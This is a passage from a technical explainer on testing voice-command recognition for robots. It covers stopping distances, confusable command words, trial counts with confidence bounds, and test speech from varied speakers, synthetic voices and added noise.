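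On heavy or walking robots, most of the stopping distance may come after the recogniser has finished. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a test without speech in which two humanoids carried a load at up to 0.5 metres a second. The software sent the stop signal within a millisecond, and the robots' controllers picked it up at most about 14 milliseconds later, but the load moved another 47 cm. This was a single run, and the cause of the extra motion is unclear. Still, a faster recogniser would have made almost no difference to that stop.

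People may also be moving while a robot stops. ISO 13855, an international standard for placing safety devices such as light curtains, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. Ding and colleagues use the standard to calculate how far such a device must be from a humanoid. At that walking speed, someone approaching the arm in the first example would cover almost a metre in the 0.61 seconds the arm takes to stop, much farther than the arm would move.

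### Choosing words that are hard to confuse

The builder can avoid some errors by choosing different command words. Lachenani, Kheddar and Ouldzmirli (2025), in *Improving Pretrained YAMNet for Enhanced Speech Command Detection via Transfer Learning*, adapted a general sound-recognition network to Warden's ten commands. Its accuracy was 95.28% overall and 97.27% on "right", but only 89.23% on "go" and 89.11% on "on". It tended to confuse "go" and "on" with "no" and "off". Cerutti, Cavigelli and colleagues (2022), in *Sub-mW Keyword Spotting on an MCU*, simplified a network to run on very little power. Errors in the simplified versions clustered in pairs such as "no" and "go", or "down" and "no".

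How serious a confusion is depends on which word the robot mistakes for the other. A robot that takes "go" for "no" probably stays where it is, but one that takes "no" for "go" may start moving just as someone shouts to prevent a mistake. Lachenani and colleagues' network recognised 92.22% of the "no" clips, so it mistook at most about 8% of them for "go". That upper limit is high enough to make "go" a poor choice for starting a robot. "Go" also rhymes with "whoa", which some people shout to stop things. "On" and "off" are a bad pair for anything that grips by suction, since switching off by mistake drops the load.

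Published tables often leave out which command was mistaken for which. *Advancing Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a wheelchair that obeyed "stop" in 100 of 100 voice trials, "left" in 95 and "right" in 90. It is reassuring that "stop" did best, but the table counts only successes, so it doesn't show whether any failed "left" or "right" was recognized as a different command.

A robot can also mistake a word outside its command list for a command. *Temporal Feedback Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Speech Command Recognition* (2019) found that its networks tended to mistake "follow" for "forward" and "learn" for "left". A user who says "follow me" to a robot that knows only "forward" might send it straight ahead. An improved network halved these errors. More training on similar words can also help, but only if the words differ enough. *LLM-Synth4KWS* (2025) used a language model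 and synthetic speech to produce confusable examples, and reports an average improvement of 11.3% in a measure based on the trade-off curve, across nine groups of similar words. The group that contained "three" and "tree" got slightly worse, perhaps because the synthetic voices pronounced the two almost identically.

Longer wake words are usually less likely to be confused with other words. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) calls "Anne" a bad wake word because it sounds like the very common "and", whereas "Anastasia" resembles few other words. The paper estimates how easily a candidate would be confused with the rest of the vocabulary. Of five invented wake words, "Kitt" scored worst and "Computer" best, but "Tee One Thousand" did worse than the shorter "Threepio".

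For a robot, this advice suits "go" better than "stop". A longer start command, such as "begin moving", only delays the user by a fraction of a second while the robot stands still. If a longer stop command takes an extra 0.4 seconds to say, an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second travels another 10 cm. A short stop word may bring more false activations, but in most states it does little harm if the robot occasionally halts because someone said "shop".

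A short list of commands helps too, as the comparison between ten and 35 words suggests. Cerutti and colleagues recommend avoiding very similar words or using the context to limit which words the robot accepts. If a robot has just asked "Shall I start?", it can accept only "yes" and "no", so it cannot mishear "no" as "go" and start moving.

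## How is a failure test designed, and how many trials does it need?

A failure test starts with a list of hazards. For each combination of command and robot state, the tester asks what would happen if the robot missed the command, confused it with another, obeyed it late or acted on it when the user hadn't given it. For an arm on a wheelchair, the list might include pressing a cup against the user's mouth after a missed "stop", or swinging towards the user because someone on television said "go". Many combinations turn out to be harmless, and the tester can leave them out.

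Each remaining error needs a limit, and one way to choose it is to work out how often the user would encounter the error. If the user needs to stop the arm once a day, the robot would miss the command about once in 100 days at a miss rate of 1%, and about once in three years at 0.1%. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on what the arm does next and whether the user can reach a stop button. The limits are a matter of judgement, so the tester should write them down before the test, when nobody knows which ones the robot can meet. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) fixed their pass marks before computing any results in *Synthetic Twins*, a study of artificial test speech.

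The limits in the table below are invented. The last column gives the smallest test that can show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the limit.

| Error | State of the arm | Limit | Smallest test, if no error occurs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Missed "stop" | Moving near the user | 1% | 299 spoken stops |
| Arm still moving 0.5 seconds after "stop" | Moving near the user | 5% | 59 spoken stops |
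| "Stop" taken for "go" | Moving near the user | 0.1% | 2,995 spoken stops |
| "No" taken for "go" | At rest near the user | 1% | 299 spoken "no"s |
| "Go" when nobody said it | At rest near the user | 1 in 100 hours | 300 hours of sound |
| "Stop" when nobody said it | Moving with an empty gripper | 1 an hour | 3 hours of sound |

### How many trials a limit needs

If a recogniser misses a share *p* of spoken stops and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

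*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm stopped in all 20 of its trials, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its miss rate at 95% confidence. An arm that missed one "stop" in ten would still get through 20 trials without a miss 12% of the time. For larger tests with no misses, the bound is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. Showing a miss rate under 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and showing one under 0.1% takes 2,995.

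These are the smallest possible tests, and a good recogniser can easily fail them. One that misses 0.2% of stops, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. A larger test can allow some misses. If it allows one, the tester needs 473 trials to show a miss rate under 1%, and the same recogniser passes 76% of the time. If it allows two, the tester needs 628 trials, and the recogniser passes 87% of the time.

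The tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one miss and then carries on to 473 gives the recogniser a second chance to pass. A recogniser with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time, when it should pass no more than 5%.

For false activations, the test is measured in hours of sound instead of trials. If false activations occur independently at a rate of *r* an hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*. Ten hours without a false activation therefore give a 95% upper bound of 0.3 an hour, or more than two in an eight-hour day. Warden, for example, ran a recogniser on a ten-minute stream and found no false activations in the parts without speech. Even if the whole ten minutes had been free of speech, the upper bound would be 18 an hour.

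Testing on 300 hours of recorded sound can take much less than 300 hours, because software can process a recording faster than it plays. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran a wake-phrase detector on eight processor cores, and it needed about 0.21 seconds of computing for each second of sound. At that rate, it would process 300 hours in under three days. The recordings must be different, because playing one hour 300 times provides no more evidence than playing it once.

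### Why repeats by one speaker count for less

So far the calculation has treated each "stop" as if it came from a different person, picked at random from the robot's future users. In practice, testers often ask a few people to repeat the word many times. If the recogniser handles someone's accent badly, it will probably keep missing that person's commands, and when it handles the accent well, a fifteenth "stop" from the same person adds little evidence to the first fourteen.

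The within-speaker correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one person's trials are. It is 0 if the result of one trial says nothing about the same speaker's next, and 1 if all of a speaker's trials have the same result. With an overall miss rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, a recogniser that has just missed someone has about an 11% chance of missing them next time (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99). If each speaker says the word *m* times, then *n* recordings are worth roughly

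*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent trials. For 20 speakers with 15 repeats each, that is 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 125. If the recogniser misses none of them, the upper bound is 2.4% instead of the 1.0% that 300 independent trials would give. The table shows other ways of collecting the recordings, with the same correlation.

| Speakers | Repeats each | Recordings | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound with no miss |
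|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 189 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 120 | 3 | 360 | 300 | 1.0% |

Ten times as many recordings from the same 20 people help less than the same number of recordings from 100 people. However many recordings the 20 people make, they count as at most 200 independent trials (20 / 0.1), so the bound cannot fall below 1.5%.

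The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a test with no misses cannot be used to check it. A tester can estimate the correlation from a pilot test hard enough to produce errors, or repeat the calculation with a higher value. At 0.3, the 300 recordings from 20 speakers count as only 58 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5.1%. The formula is also an approximation, and no formula can make up for kinds of speaker who are absent from the test. If a recogniser fails completely for one user in 20, a random sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of including none of those users.

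### Collecting the sound

The test needs four kinds of sound. The first is spoken commands, preferably a few from each of many people. Warden's recording page showed the words in random order, because people's pronunciation can change when they say the same word several times in a row. His test set has just over 11,000 recordings of 35 words, or a little over 300 per word. That would barely be enough to show a miss rate under 1% for "stop" even if every recording came from a different speaker, and some speakers probably recorded it more than once, because he asked each volunteer to record the main command words five times.

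The next inputs to test are words that sound like the command. In *GraphemeAug*, Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025) made such phrases by adding, deleting or replacing letters in "Hey Google" and had a speech synthesiser read out the results, such as "Hey Poogle" and "Rey Gougle". They also collected 3,779 human recordings of similar phrases that people might really say. Their baseline detector scored an ordinary phrase higher than a genuine "Hey Google" in 0.35% of random pairings, compared with 2.2% for the human recordings of similar phrases and 3.1% for the synthetic ones. A test with only ordinary speech would therefore have understated the error rate on similar phrases by a factor of at least six.

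However, spelling is only a rough guide to sound. "Dough" rhymes with "go" but is four letter changes away from it, so a tester should also read the candidates aloud. Testers can also use ready-made collections of similar phrases. *LLM-Synth4KWS* uses LibriPhrase, which has 39,000 pairs such as "apartment" and "abatement".

The near-sounding words in the test should differ from those used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on synthetic versions of the 3,779 phrases they later used to test it. On those phrases, its error in random pairings fell from 2.2% to 1.0%. On the letter-changed phrases, its error rose from 3.1% to 8.3%. A tester who used only the first set would have concluded that the detector had improved.

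The third kind of sound is ordinary conversation, which should include the command words used in other ways, such as "let's go", "don't go yet" and "the bus stop". For each of these, the tester decides beforehand what the robot should do.

The last kind is long recordings without commands, used to measure false activations per hour. These must contain plenty of speech, because even hundreds of hours of refrigerator hum would reveal little about how often a robot would activate by accident in a family kitchen. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes an experiment that played 24-hour sets of television, news and other recordings to smart speakers. Speech regularly set the speakers off by accident, but a collection of recorded noise never did. In the television recordings, sounds other than speech caused accidental activations in only two cases, a ringing phone and a car horn.

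### Fixing the threshold and running the test

The tester sets the threshold before the test, using recordings from other speakers. If someone tries 100 thresholds on the test recordings and keeps the best, part of its success is luck that will not recur with new recordings. For this reason, Warden's collection comes with two lists of files, one for adjusting a recogniser and one for measuring the final version. A developer who changes the recogniser after seeing the test results also needs new test recordings.

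Kim and colleagues followed this procedure with detectors for the phrase "Hey Snips". On one set of recordings, they looked for the threshold that missed the fewest phrases while allowing at most 0.5 false activations an hour. They then applied it to fresh recordings. The full-size detector made 0.47 false activations an hour and missed 4.51% of the phrases, and a smaller version made 0.26 and missed 6.72%. Both false activation rates are below the limit, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. Five false activations in 10.6 hours, for example, would also give a rate of 0.47 an hour, but with a 95% upper bound of about 1.0, twice the limit.

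These were streaming tests, which run on continuous sound. Recognisers can do far better on separate clips. Warden's baseline recogniser got 88.2% of clips right but detected only 49.0% of the words in the ten-minute stream, including 3.0% that it labelled wrongly. A developer who saw only the clip result would expect the robot to miss about one command in eight, when it might miss half.

A streaming test needs rules to avoid counting one spoken word as several detections. Kim and colleagues move a 1.5-second window forward by 0.1 seconds at a time and treat a run of windows scoring above the threshold as one detection. A new detection can begin only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least one second has passed since the last detection. They count a phrase as detected if a detection comes between the start of the phrase and half a second after its end.

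On a robot, that time allowance should be based on the distance within which the robot has to stop. Warden's default is 750 milliseconds, which he chose to suit some existing applications. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels more than 37 cm in that time, so a "stop" that counts as a success in the stream might come too late to prevent a collision.

The tester then repeats the test on the moving robot, because a test on sound files bypasses the microphone, motor noise, controller and brakes. In each trial, a dummy takes the place of the person, and "stop" comes at a random moment so that the trials cover different speeds and positions. The tester logs what the robot recognised and how long it kept moving after the word ended. At one trial a minute, 299 stops take five hours and 2,995 take about 50. If 50 hours is too long, the tester can run the larger test on recordings only,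 but then only the software has met the 0.1% limit.

The results should list each command and each condition on its own line, with the number of trials, the number of errors and an interval. Suppose a robot misses three of 600 commands, and all three were among the 50 stops spoken while the robot was moving. The overall miss rate is 0.5%, with an upper bound of 1.3%, but the miss rate that matters is the 6% for those stops, with an upper bound of about 15%.

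Separate reporting requires more trials. Ten commands in four conditions give 40 combinations, which would need almost 12,000 trials at 299 each. It makes sense to spend most of the trials on the few combinations that could injure someone and accept wide intervals for the rest. Some combinations will also appear to meet their limits by chance. If the true error rate were exactly 1% in all 40, about two would still have no errors in 299 trials.

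### Generating tests automatically

Recording hundreds of people is slow, so researchers have built tools that generate test speech. Most are designed for software that transcribes whole sentences, but the methods also suit commands. In the simplest version, the tester types "stop" and a speech synthesiser says it in various voices. Nobody has to label the clips, because the tester already knows the word.

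A failure might be the fault of the synthetic voice rather than the recogniser. CrossASR, a tool that Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023) study in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, deals with this by playing each clip to several recognisers. If the one under test gets it wrong but another gets it right, the clip is presumably intelligible, and the tool records a failure. If they all get it wrong, the tool sets the clip aside as undecided, even when the cause is a weakness that all the recognisers share.

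Many failures on synthetic speech do not occur with human speech. Lau and colleagues tested five recognisers on clips from four synthesisers and on human recordings of the same sentences. Depending on the recogniser, between 13% and 34% of the failures were false alarms, meaning that the recogniser understood the human recording. False alarms waste a developer's time, but missed failures are worse for a robot, because a recogniser that handles every synthetic "stop" might still miss the word when a frightened person says it.

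Tuncer and colleagues made synthetic copies of 507 recorded Turkish sentences and asked how many randomly chosen real recordings would be needed to estimate a recogniser's error rate equally well. With one synthesiser's standard voices, the 507 copies were worth about nine real recordings. The best set, which imitated each speaker's voice and added the background noise and tone of the original recording, was worth 122 with six recognisers (95% interval 49 to 239) and 70 with 19. Another synthesiser best reproduced which sentences were hard, but the recognisers made so few errors on its imitated voices that the set was worth only three. The figures for single English commands could be quite different, but a tester still should not count 3,000 synthetic stop commands as 3,000 people in the formula for the upper bound.

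In metamorphic testing, as *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) explains, the tester changes an existing clip by a fixed rule and checks whether the outputs for the two versions are related as they should be. If a recogniser outputs "stop" for a recording, it should also output "stop" when the recording is slightly faster or quieter, or begins a tenth of a second later. Lau and colleagues describe a tool, ASRTest, that also adds noise and echo. The tester does not need to know what the person said, so the method works on unlabelled sound from the robot's own surroundings.

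The same property makes the method miss consistent errors. A recogniser passes every test if it mistakes a speaker's "no" for "go" in the original recording and in every altered copy. The changes must also be small enough that a person would still understand the word, so someone has to listen to the copies to check. 100 altered copies of one recording still come from one speaker, so they add very little to the number of independent trials.

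A more recent approach searches for speech that causes errors. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) presents GATAS, a tool that works inside a speech synthesiser, where a list of numbers represents each sound of the sentence. GATAS blends these numbers with random ones, using a separate weight for each sound, and plays the resulting audio to the recogniser. It keeps the versions that change the transcript most while staying closest to the original audio, alters their weights and tries again, up to 10,000 times. The search took just under four minutes per sentence on average.

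The researchers tested GATAS on 100 sentences with a small version of Whisper. GATAS changed the transcript of 98 of them, for example by turning "light" into "night". A version of the search that mixed noise directly into the sound succeeded 99 times, but ten listeners rated the clarity of its clips at 1.24 out of 5. They rated GATAS's clips at 4.81, close to the 4.92 they gave the unaltered synthetic speech. A tester could use such a search to look for a natural-sounding "no" that the robot mistakes for "go".

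The tool searches for failures and counts any change in the transcript as a success, so the 98% is not a failure rate. In one example, "hikes" became "Heiks", which is hardly more than a spelling mistake. The search also does not measure how often real users would pronounce a word in the way that causes the error. The listeners rated only how clear and coherent the clips were, and did not write down the words. If the search had changed "light" so much that people heard "night", the recogniser would have been right to transcribe "night". A tester who finds a dangerous "no" this way should therefore ask a few listeners which word they hear, and then have people say it to the robot.

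## How does the choice of test speech change the result?

The same network can score well or badly depending on where the test recordings come from. In *PatchDSU*, Chernyak, Segal and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Warden's Speech Commands and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a word's occurrences that the network detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The network scored 98 on the Speech Commands test clips, 74 on words cut from audiobooks and 52 on words cut from TED talks.

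A claim that a recogniser is 98% accurate usually refers to its score on Speech Commands, which *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) calls the most famous open benchmark for keyword spotting.

### How Speech Commands was made

When Warden began, most recordings suitable for keyword spotting belonged to companies or cost money. The free collections held whole sentences and didn't mark where each word began. He released the first version of his dataset in August 2017 and the second in 2018. The second has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Some later papers give other figures. For example, *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* gives the second version's totals for clips and speakers but the first version's count of 30 words.

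Most of the speakers were volunteers who recorded themselves through a web page on a phone or laptop, though the page didn't support iPhones. The page showed each word for 1.5 seconds while it recorded, then paused for a second before the next. A full session had 135 recordings and took about six minutes. For privacy, Warden asked people to sit alone in a room with the door closed.

Warden then cleaned the recordings. Software discarded those that were nearly silent and cut the rest to their loudest second, which tends to put the word in the middle of the clip. A paid worker listened to each clip and typed the word they heard, and Warden removed the clip if it didn't match the word shown to the speaker.

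The collection became the standard largely because it is convenient. It is free, even for commercial use, and small enough for a laptop, and its fixed test files let teams compare results. Warden also chose the ten standard commands to be useful for robots and household devices. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained more than 300 networks, using only this collection.

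Even the version of the collection used for testing affects the score. A network that Warden trained on version 1 got 85.4% of version 1's test clips right but 82.7% of version 2's.

### What a score on it leaves out

The volunteers read single words from a screen, close to a microphone, with no reason to hurry or be afraid. Someone whose robot is about to hit them may scream "stop" from across the room, at a higher pitch and with a much longer vowel. A word that lasts more than a second doesn't fit in a clip.

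Ordinary conversation also differs because people shorten words and run them together. The table gives the F1 scores of Chernyak and colleagues' standard network, trained only on Speech Commands. For the last column, they shifted the clips slightly, so that a clip could include part of a neighbouring word.

| Test speech | Commands and other words | Commands only | Commands only, clips shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
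| Speech Commands | 98 | not given | not given |
| Books read aloud | 74 | 84 | 80 |
| TED talks | 52 | 78 | 63 |

Some of the drop may come from how the researchers made the clips. Software located the words in the recordings, and for the talks it also produced the transcripts, so some clips may be badly cut or contain the wrong word. The TED test leaves out "stop", "left" and "yes" because the researchers found too few examples. It therefore doesn't measure how well "stop", the most important command on a moving robot, is recognized.

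A developer who chooses a recogniser by its Speech Commands score may pick one that does worse on other speech. Chernyak and colleagues designed a training method that varies the statistics of small patches of the spectrogram, to prepare the network for unfamiliar recordings. One version raised the score on Speech Commands from 98.1 to 98.4 and the score on books from 74 to 81, but lowered the score on talks from 52 to 44.

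The collection also provides little information about which speakers the recogniser works for. Warden wanted a wide variety of accents but, again for privacy, did not ask speakers about themselves, so nobody can work out a separate score for children or for people with a particular accent. A recogniser with an overall accuracy of 98% could be 99.5% accurate for 95 speakers in every 100 and 70% accurate for the other five.

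The cleaning probably removed some of the speakers whose words are hardest for a recogniser to identify. A clip stayed in only if a stranger could identify the word. This is a sensible way to check labels, but it also filters out speech that strangers find hard to understand, including that of many people who might want a voice-controlled wheelchair.

### How a test can flatter a recogniser

A common mistake is to have the same speakers in the training and test recordings. Speech Commands has about 40 clips per speaker on average. If a developer shuffled all the clips and set aside a tenth for testing, a typical speaker would have about 36 clips in the training set and four in the test set. The network could then do better on those four clips because it had learned that person's voice, microphone and room, an advantage it would not have with a stranger.

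The official lists put each speaker in only one part of the collection, according to *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*. The speaker numbers identify browser sessions, so a volunteer who returned on another device could be in two parts, but this is probably rare. The same voices are more likely to end up in both the training and test sets when a small team records its own commands with a few colleagues and shuffles the files. If the robot will obey only one person, training on that person's voice is fine, but the test recordings should come from a different day.

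Wrong training labels reduce accuracy less than one might expect. *FedAudio* (2022) deliberately corrupted labels in Speech Commands. Accuracy fell by 0.38 percentage points with an error ratio of 0.1 and by about five points with a ratio of 0.5.

Wrong labels in a test usually lower the score, because the recogniser is marked wrong for a correct answer. Two wrong labels among 300 "stop" clips would add 0.7 percentage points to the apparent miss rate, which is most of a 1% limit. But a wrong label can also hide a dangerous error. If a volunteer sees "go" but says "no", and the worker who checks the clip types "go", a recogniser that mistakes the "no" for "go" is marked correct.

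Only one worker checked each clip in Speech Commands, using the list of expected words as a guide, so the remaining label errors are probably concentrated among similar words. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the causes of label errors in another sound collection included confusing labels, human error and faint sounds that some listeners missed.

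Testers often recheck only the clips where the recogniser was marked wrong. This can raise the score but never lower it, because it corrects wrong labels that counted against the recogniser but not those that counted in its favour. Testers should also listen to a random sample of the clips marked right, without seeing the labels.

The "unknown" class can also make a test too easy. In the standard set-up, it consists of the 25 words in the collection that are not among the ten commands, and the same words appear in training and in the test. A network can do well by learning to reject only those words, such as "bird" and "Marvin", while a robot in a kitchen has to reject thousands. Chernyak and colleagues made the network reject a much wider range of words from the books and talks. Including these words lowered its score from 84 to 74 on books and from 78 to 52 on talks. The researchers attribute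 the drops to both the different words and the different recording quality.

The remedy is to take the non-command speech from another dataset. *Scalable Keyword Spotting via Modular Network Expansion* (2026) uses Speech Commands for the commands, but measures false activations on Common Voice, a large collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences.

### A robot tested on artificial voices

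In *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control*, Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues (2026) built a command recogniser for a factory robot arm that works beside people. They trained it on 40 synthetic voices saying "pick" and "place". It recognised 93% of the test commands, while the open-source speech recognisers Vosk and Kaldi recognised 87% and 89%.

All three figures come from the same 200 clips of synthetic speech. The researchers also had the real arm carry out spoken commands, but they don't report how many people spoke or how often the arm responded correctly. They acknowledge that artificial voices may not cover the range of voices in a factory, and they leave tests with shop-floor recordings to future work.

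The clips came from the collection of 40 voices, so many of them must share a voice. The paper describes the test clips as held out but doesn't say whether their voices also occur in the training set. If they do, the 93% may overstate performance even on synthetic speech.

The new recogniser's lead over Kaldi is about eight of the 200 clips. Even if all the clips were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 88% to 95%. The paper's interval is much narrower, from 92.2% to 93.4%, and comes from repeating the experiment five times with different random seeds. It shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it would change with other voices.

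The comparison also favours the new recogniser, which had been trained on these two words. Vosk and Kaldi used their general English models, so they could return any word in their vocabularies, such as "pig" or "plays". A fairer test would have restricted them to the same two commands.

Kolanur and colleagues published a confusion matrix in which every error was a substitution. The recogniser mistook "pick" for "place" eight times and "place" for "pick" seven times. The matrix has no row for other speech or silence, so it gives no false-activation rate.

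A two-word test can show that a recogniser tells those two words apart, but random guessing would get about half of them right. The result is weak evidence of how the recogniser would handle a larger vocabulary, because the number of possible confusions grows quickly. Two commands can be confused in two ways ("pick" for "place" and the reverse), and ten commands in 90. The two words did not include "stop", which the researchers list with "emergency halt" among the commands to add later.

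Synthetic speech can still be good enough for comparing recognisers. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), which tests whether voice assistants keep one user's secrets from another, used synthetic voices and then repeated part of the test with 586 recordings from 18 people. The stronger systems again did better than the weaker ones, which still performed poorly. The task is very different from recognising "stop", but the result suggests that a ranking based on synthetic speech may hold for human speech even if the exact error rates don't.

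An improvement on synthetic speech sometimes fails to carry over to human speech. In some of their training data, Zhang and colleagues made the synthetic voices imitate the rhythm and voice of real recordings. This cut the detector's error in random pairings from 4.3% to 3.1% on synthetic phrases that resemble "Hey Google", but left it at 2.2% on human recordings of similar phrases. A team that tested only with synthetic phrases would have wrongly expected fewer errors when real users said similar phrases.

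### Accents

*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much accents can matter. The researchers asked 78 people in the US to record sentences such as "I'm on Geary", using 29 San Francisco street names. They ran the recordings through 15 speech recognition models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft and checked whether the street name was right, allowing for some alternative spellings.

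On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. They were right 64% of the time for people whose primary language was English and 46% of the time for everyone else. The researchers also calculated how far each error would send a driver from the right place, and this distance was twice as large for people whose primary language wasn't English. That group may be small, since it makes up only 14 of the 92 speakers in the data the researchers released, which partly overlap with the data in the study.

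These sentences resemble robot commands because one short word carries the meaning and the rest of the sentence does little to help a recogniser guess it. But street names such as "Arguello" are rare and hard to spell, so a recogniser should do much better on "stop". The gap between groups of speakers might also be smaller for common words. With robot commands too, a model with a low error rate on ordinary test sentences can fail on the one word that matters, and fail more often for some speakers than for others.

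The researchers then tried to improve a small version of Whisper with synthetic speech. They first cloned the voices of people with foreign accents, but the software removed the accents. The clone of a German speaker, for example, still sounded like that person but had an American accent in English. This is a serious problem for tests built from cloned voices, because the list of speakers may look diverse when the accents are not.

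They worked around the problem by having the software speak a sentence in another language with the street name in it, such as "Estoy en Washington". The software pronounced "Washington" with Spanish sounds, and they extracted that word as a clip. They did this in 16 languages and trained Whisper on fewer than 1,000 of the clips.

Zhou and colleagues tested the new model on real voices. In their summary, they report that accuracy rose by nearly 60% for people whose primary language was not English. In the detailed results, the increase is 116% for this group and 60% for multilingual speakers, so they may have mixed up the two groups in the summary. Both figures are relative gains. For example, a 60% gain would raise accuracy from 30% to 48%, which still leaves more than half the names wrong.

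Most of the gain seems to depend on training with the same names that appear in the test. When the researchers trained on other street names, overall accuracy rose only from 40% to 46%. This matters less for a robot, since its builder knows all the commands in advance and can generate "stop" in 16 accents. But that approach still needs testing with real speakers. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that people who share an accent still differ from one another, and that synthetic versions may miss much of this variety.

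### Children and people with impaired speech

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, so their voices are higher, and younger ones may not pronounce every sound clearly. *ChildVox* (2026), a set of tests for software that analyses children's speech, notes that many studies have found that recognisers trained on adult speech do much worse at transcribing children.

*Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (2025) tested keyword spotting, which is closer to what a robot does. The system was trained on adults' speech and tested on children's, using features from Wav2Vec2, a network that learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. With a set of 30 keywords, the best version had a miss rate of 5.5% and a false-alarm probability of 1.6%. At that miss rate, a "stop" command would fail about once in 18 attempts. These figures are the best from a comparison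 of several networks and their layers, so they may be slightly optimistic.

A robot may confuse similar commands when children say them, even if it can tell them apart when adults do. *Towards few-shot isolated word reading assessment* (2025) matched recordings of single words against stored examples to check whether children had read them correctly. The method worked best when both recordings came from adults and worst when it compared children with adults. It had trouble telling words such as "nee" (Afrikaans for "no") from similar ones, but was much better at this with adult speech.

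Speech recognition is harder for assistive robots, because some conditions that make a joystick hard to use also affect speech. Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders caused by damage to the nerves or muscles that control speaking. It can blur consonants, distort vowels and change the speed of speech. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), recognisers often get more than 30% of words wrong when the impairment is moderate and more than 60% when it is severe.

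Those figures are for free transcription, where the recogniser chooses among tens of thousands of words. It should do better with only ten commands, but there is no reliable way to convert one error rate into the other. Dysarthria also takes several forms that distort speech in different ways, so a good result for one person may not apply to another.

Stuttering causes a problem for a recogniser that expects a word to fit in a one-second window, because a speaker may repeat the first sound of "stop" several times before finishing the word. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) adapted speech recognisers to stuttered Mandarin. Synthetic stuttering consistently improved recognition, and adding recordings of people who stutter generally improved it further.

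For a robot with one user, the best test speech is that person's own. The limit on what repeated recordings can prove matters less here, because only the user's "stop" and a caregiver's need to work so reliably. But the user's voice may change with tiredness, illness or medication, so 299 recordings from one afternoon would be a poor sample, and making them would be exhausting. Thirty recordings a day for ten days, some in the morning and some late in the evening, would give a much better idea of how often the robot will miss the command.

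## How do noise and room acoustics change the result?

To test a recogniser in noise, engineers usually add recorded noise to clean clips. They set the amount with the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(*P*(speech) / *P*(noise)),

where *P*, the power, is the average of the squared samples. At 5 dB the speech has about 3.2 times the power of the noise, and at −15 dB the noise has about 32 times the power of the speech. To reach an SNR of *S* decibels, software multiplies every noise sample by

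*g* = √( *P*(speech) / (*P*(noise) × 10^(*S*/10)) )

and adds the result to the speech. Suppose a recording of "stop" has a power of 0.01 and a recording of a motor has a power of 0.04. For a mixture at 5 dB, *g* is √(0.01 / (0.04 × 3.16)), or 0.281. The scaled noise has a power of about 0.0032, and 0.01 is 3.2 times that.

The measured SNR depends on which samples count as speech. If "stop" fills half of a one-second clip and the rest is silent, averaging over the whole clip halves the speech power and lowers the SNR by 3 dB. Two testers could then label the same mixture 5 dB and 8 dB. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a test of speech recognition at a distance, avoids this by measuring only while the person is speaking.

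Mixing noise into recorded speech lets a tester use the same recording of "stop" at every noise level. However, a simple mixture leaves out echo and the effect of the speaker's distance, and it includes the robot's motor noise only if the tester recorded it. The speakers also recorded in quiet rooms, so they didn't raise their voices as people do in noise.

### Training with noise

Baranger and Maison mixed noise into speech to test how training with noise affects a command recogniser. They built 40 variants of five kinds of network, with between 20,000 and 37 million weights, and trained each on Speech Commands under five conditions. One used the clean clips. Another used SpecAugment, which hides parts of the spectrogram and changes the speed of the speech. The other three added vehicle and motor sounds, explosions and gunshots, or both, at a random SNR between −5 and 25 dB.

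Four of the six test sets used the same 11,000 or so Speech Commands clips. One had no noise, and the other three had noise at 5 dB, one with the noises from training, one with new recordings of similar noises, and one with noises from MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise. The other two sets came from Common Voice and an older Texas Instruments (TI) speech collection.

The table gives the lowest error rates in the study, so a typical variant did worse. "Noise-trained" means with both groups of noises.

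| Test set | Clean-trained, spectrogram | Noise-trained, spectrogram | Noise-trained, HuBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speech Commands, clean | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| With noises used in training | 13.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| With new noises of similar kinds | 15.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| With MUSAN noises | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| TI | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
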